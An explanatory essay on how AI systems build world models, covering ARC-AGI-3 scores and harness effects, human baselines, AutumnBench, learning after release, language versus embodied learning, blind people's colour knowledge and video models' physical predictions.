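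| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Semi-private | Common set-up | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Semi-private | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

### Why one model has two scores

A model plays a game through a harness, a program that shows it the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why the common harness had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see only about the last 42 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games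 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same contrast for the newer model. With the common harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. With OpenAI's features, it scored 99.9%, and still scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", so memory made more difference than extra thinking.

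The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by defending a single set-up as the fair way to compare companies' models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. For a comparison with people, the higher score seems more appropriate, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

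### What the human score means

The claim that people solve 100% of the games means that at least two out of about ten people beat each one, not that a typical person can beat them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) finished the game. All ten players beat one game, but only 2 of 14 beat another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder set with the worse memory, so it is probably better at these games than most people by either score.

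The model also needs less experience than people do. With OpenAI's features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline favors people, because it is the median among those who finished the level and leaves out everyone who got stuck. But the 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they won.

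Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand on where things were, which rules it had found and what it planned to do next. One note described the state by recording the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes recorded what happened when Astra clicked on a certain place, which is part of the transition function. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for navigating a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrols, along with one that compared its predictions with what it saw. The general model built an explicit world model while playing, though nobody at OpenAI had designed a component to predict this particular game.

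Before these results, the gap between models and people seemed to come from architecture and training. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in spring 2026 that current systems reason well only where they already have plenty of knowledge, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the subject in this way. ARC Prize had also wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it solved. Its testers now report that the best models tend either to miss a game's rules altogether or to grasp them and play in about as many actions as people do.

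Training data may account for part of the improvement. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar games and practise on them, and ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the earlier tests' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. The games are also much simpler than most of life. The same action in the same state always has the same result, every game has an end, and a person who succeeds typically needs only about eight minutes. The result shows that a trained model can learn a small new world as fast as a person, but nobody has tested whether it can match what a person learns over years in a large one.

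### Knowing more than how to win

A player can win a game without knowing everything about it, just as the corridor robot can reach cell 5 without knowing how slippery the floor is. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests for knowledge that winning doesn't require. It has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks in each. In the first, the player fills in a hidden part of the final picture in a sequence. In the second, the player finds a series of actions that reaches a goal, and in the third, the player identifies the moment when the world's rules change.

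These tasks need different parts of the transition function. Suppose somebody lays a sticky mat in the corridor, so that moves succeed 30% of the time instead of 80%. The probability that a move fails rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so each failure is 3.5 times as likely with the mat as without it. A robot that initially gave the mat odds of 1 to 99 should give it odds of about 1.5 to 1 after four failures in a row. But a robot that only ever learned "go right" doesn't know that moves normally succeed 80% of the time, so it can't infer anything from the four failures.

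The researchers tested 517 people. They first compared them with Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people did better than all three, according to PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, the version of the work at the 2026 ICML conference, tests five models, and people still did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap partly to differences in how people and models explore. More computing power helped the models in only some of the worlds.

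If exploration is the problem, better training could fix it, and the result doesn't suggest that trained models are limited in principle. All these models are older than Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 also depends heavily on exploration, so the gap may have shrunk. Testing Astra on the AutumnBench tasks would be useful. A system that won nearly every ARC game but couldn't tell when a rule had changed would have learned more about how to win than about how the world works.

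### Learning after release

A person who learns a game on Monday still knows it on Friday, but Astra can use its notes about a game later only if a program stores them and shows them to it again. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after release. When the world changes, engineers collect new data, choose a training method and build a new model.

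Engineers now choose the data a model learns from and when it switches between ways of learning. Dupoux and colleagues contrast this with a toddler who gets a new toy. The child may try things at random, copy another child, listen to a parent's explanation, or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and nobody schedules these activities. They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, as V-JEPA does from video. System B learns from the results of its own actions, as a reinforcement learner does. System M would take over the engineers' job by switching between the two and selecting the data each learns from.

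System A, which learns from observation, and System B, which learns from action, make up for each other's weaknesses. Observation provides plenty of data but is a poor guide to what causes what. Action reveals causes but takes many attempts, especially for a body that can move in hundreds of ways. If A has already compressed what the system sees into a few useful quantities, B has much less to search through. Dupoux and colleagues suggest setting up System M and the starting states of A and B by a process modelled on evolution, in which an outer search selects for systems that learn well during their lifetimes. So they would build in a scaffold for learning and leave the content to experience, the same division Byrnes makes for the brain.

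A released model's weights do usually stay fixed, but in saying "essentially nothing" they overlook what systems now keep outside those weights. Some chatbots save notes about their users from one conversation to the next. In Bedi (2026), *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a software company reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96% on the public games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is the company's own result, on games anyone can study, so it is little evidence of general ability. But it does show one model's experience helping another without any change to either one's weights, much as a person's written instructions help a colleague.

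Written notes suit rules and facts better than skills. A person can't learn to ride a bicycle from a manual, and a robot that adjusts its grip to compensate for a worn gripper may not be able to describe the adjustment. To learn such skills, a network probably has to change its weights, which it can do after release. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% on the first ARC test with methods that trained the network further during the test. In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day based on users' reactions to its suggestions. Engineers still ran that process and decided what counted as success.

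The obstacle therefore lies in architecture and engineering. A network that keeps training on whatever data it receives may forget old skills, and users could teach it errors, by accident or on purpose, so companies have a reason to keep its weights fixed. In two years, notes and summaries have made fixed weights much less limiting in practice. Nobody has yet shown a general system that keeps improving for years from its own unfiltered experience, as a person does.

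People are also uneven in how they update their models. They revise their model of a closed bridge overnight, but can hold a wrong belief about motion despite years of evidence against it. The students who drew curved paths had been watching balls roll since infancy, and some had attended lectures on exactly this kind of motion.

### Language first or last

Pezzulo and colleagues think that current AI acquires its knowledge in the wrong order. A child first learns about space, objects and people by moving around among them, and then attaches language to this model of the world. Many robot systems instead start with a language model trained on text and add vision and movement later. A child who hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" already knows what cups weigh, how things break and that people get upset when they do, so the words only have to bring this knowledge to mind.

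Pezzulo and colleagues also argue that an animal's model begins with its own body. To stay alive, the animal must predict its own temperature, energy and movements, and a simple animal may model little else. When researchers fixed a roundworm in place, its neurons still ran through their patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. More complex animals seem to reuse old circuits for new purposes. In rats, for example, some hippocampal cells that fire at particular places also fire at particular pitches when the rat has to hold down a lever until a rising sound reaches the right note. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that human abstract reasoning similarly grew out of circuits for moving around.

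This evidence supports their account of how animals came to have their models. It is weaker as an argument about machines, because a machine could build the same model by learning things in a different order. A network could learn from text that fragile things break when they fall and later learn from a camera what falling looks like. Bodily needs determine what an animal cares about and so what it bothers to learn, but an agent that has no hunger can still predict what a hungry animal will do.

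Pezzulo and colleagues treat the problem as one of training and data, and discuss how engineers might give future robots experience more like an animal's. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what the language means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and becomes good at imitating their messages. When one of them writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

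Language models now give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about bears. The octopus thought experiment was therefore a bad forecast of what these models could do in practice. Its philosophical claim is harder to refute because it is about meaning rather than useful replies, and no test score would settle it for those who hold it. The claim also applies to fewer systems than it did, because developers now train most leading models on images as well as text.

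### What blind people know about colour

John Locke wrote in 1690 of a blind man who, after much study, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Philosophers have long used such cases to argue that words can't replace the experience of colour. Experiments with people born blind show how much words can teach about it.

In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked sighted and blind adults about the colours of ordinary things. Blind people agreed less often on the usual colour of a particular thing, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. For example, two lemons probably match, two cars may not, and two stop signs match because their colour has a purpose. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an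 imaginary island, which nobody could have heard about before. So the blind participants had a causal model of why things have the colours they do, not just a list of remembered phrases.

People born blind also know something about how colours relate. Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis reported in 2018 that when blind people from birth judge how similar pairs of colour names are, their answers roughly reproduce the colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow. Their answers varied more from person to person than those of sighted people.

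In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny found that blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about animals' shapes and least about their colours. If people simply stored what they hear, one would expect the opposite, because colour is the easiest thing to put in a sentence ("flamingos are pink"), while few people ever describe a flamingo's outline. The blind participants seem to have worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, which is a good guide to shape but a poor one to colour.

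These studies are good evidence that language can carry more than empty words. They don't show that a world model could come from language alone, because blind people have bodies, and they know about lemons from handling them and cars from riding in them. Language supplies what sight would have added to a model that the other senses have already built. Pezzulo and colleagues could fairly cite the same experiments in support of their view.

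A text-only language model is a more extreme case, since it lacks all the senses. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated. The models came close to people's ratings of how emotional a word is. They were less accurate about how strongly people associate a word with sight or touch, and least accurate about how much it involves moving the hands or feet. Models that had also trained on images did better on the questions related to vision. The gap between the models and people therefore seems to come from missing data, and to narrow when developers add that data. If so, current models most lack data on movement, which is also the hardest kind to collect.

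### Predicting what happens next, and after that

Some physical predictions are impossible for anyone to make accurately. A billiard ball is 57 millimetres wide. If it starts 60 centimetres from a second ball and hits it almost head-on, a small error in the first ball's direction becomes an error about 9.5 times as large in the second ball's direction. After three such collisions, an error of a hundredth of a degree grows to more than 8 degrees. Kevin Smith and Edward Vul found in 2013 that people's predictions about a bouncing ball fit a mental simulation whose uncertainty grows as it runs. People make useful predictions over longer spans mainly by predicting something less exact, such as that the balls will end up scattered but still on the table.

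*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), by Saman Motamed and colleagues, allows for this uncertainty. They filmed 66 small physical events, such as a domino chain with a gap, twice each. They then gave video models the beginning of each event and had them generate the next five seconds. A model earned a perfect score if its videos differed from the real recordings no more than the two recordings of the same event differed from each other. The best model scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic-looking videos but had one of the lower scores.

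Bingyi Kang and colleagues suggest a reason in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained video models on simple simulations of moving and colliding shapes. The predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos but much worse outside it, even when the models were made larger. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching by colour before shape. If the training videos contained red balls and blue squares, a blue ball could turn into a blue square as it moved. A rule about motion would not depend on colour. However, these were small models trained on narrow data, and Hasson and colleagues would expect a wider range of videos to prevent many of the failures, because the models could then interpolate between examples.

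Models that answer questions about videos and pictures had similar trouble at about the same time. In *PhysBench* (2025), Wei Chow and colleagues asked dozens of these models about the properties of objects and what would happen to those objects. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about half the questions right, compared with about 95% for people. As with *IntPhys 2*, developers have since released much stronger systems, so these scores show the weaknesses of models in early 2025, not the abilities of today's best.

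Generated worlds have quickly come to stay consistent for longer. Google DeepMind said in December 2024 that most examples from its Genie 2 lasted 10 to 20 seconds. In August 2025 it claimed that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for several minutes, and that the model could remember what had gone out of view for up to about a minute. If a user paints a wall, walks away and comes back, the paint can still be there. This is a kind of object permanence, which the Zero-shot World Model lacks. But a room can stay the same for minutes while a cup in it falls the wrong way, and Genie 3 still gets precise physics wrong.

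Researchers disagree about the cause. LeCun blames the architecture, and wants models to predict encoded representations instead of pixels. Kang and colleagues conclude that more scale alone will not be enough. Developers of large video models are betting that more varied data and more computing power will be. Generated scenes last longer than they did two years ago, which supports the developers, but it is much less clear whether the objects in them obey physical laws. None of the three claims that a trained network could never predict the physical world as well as a person, who may also make mistakes, such as expecting the ball to curve.
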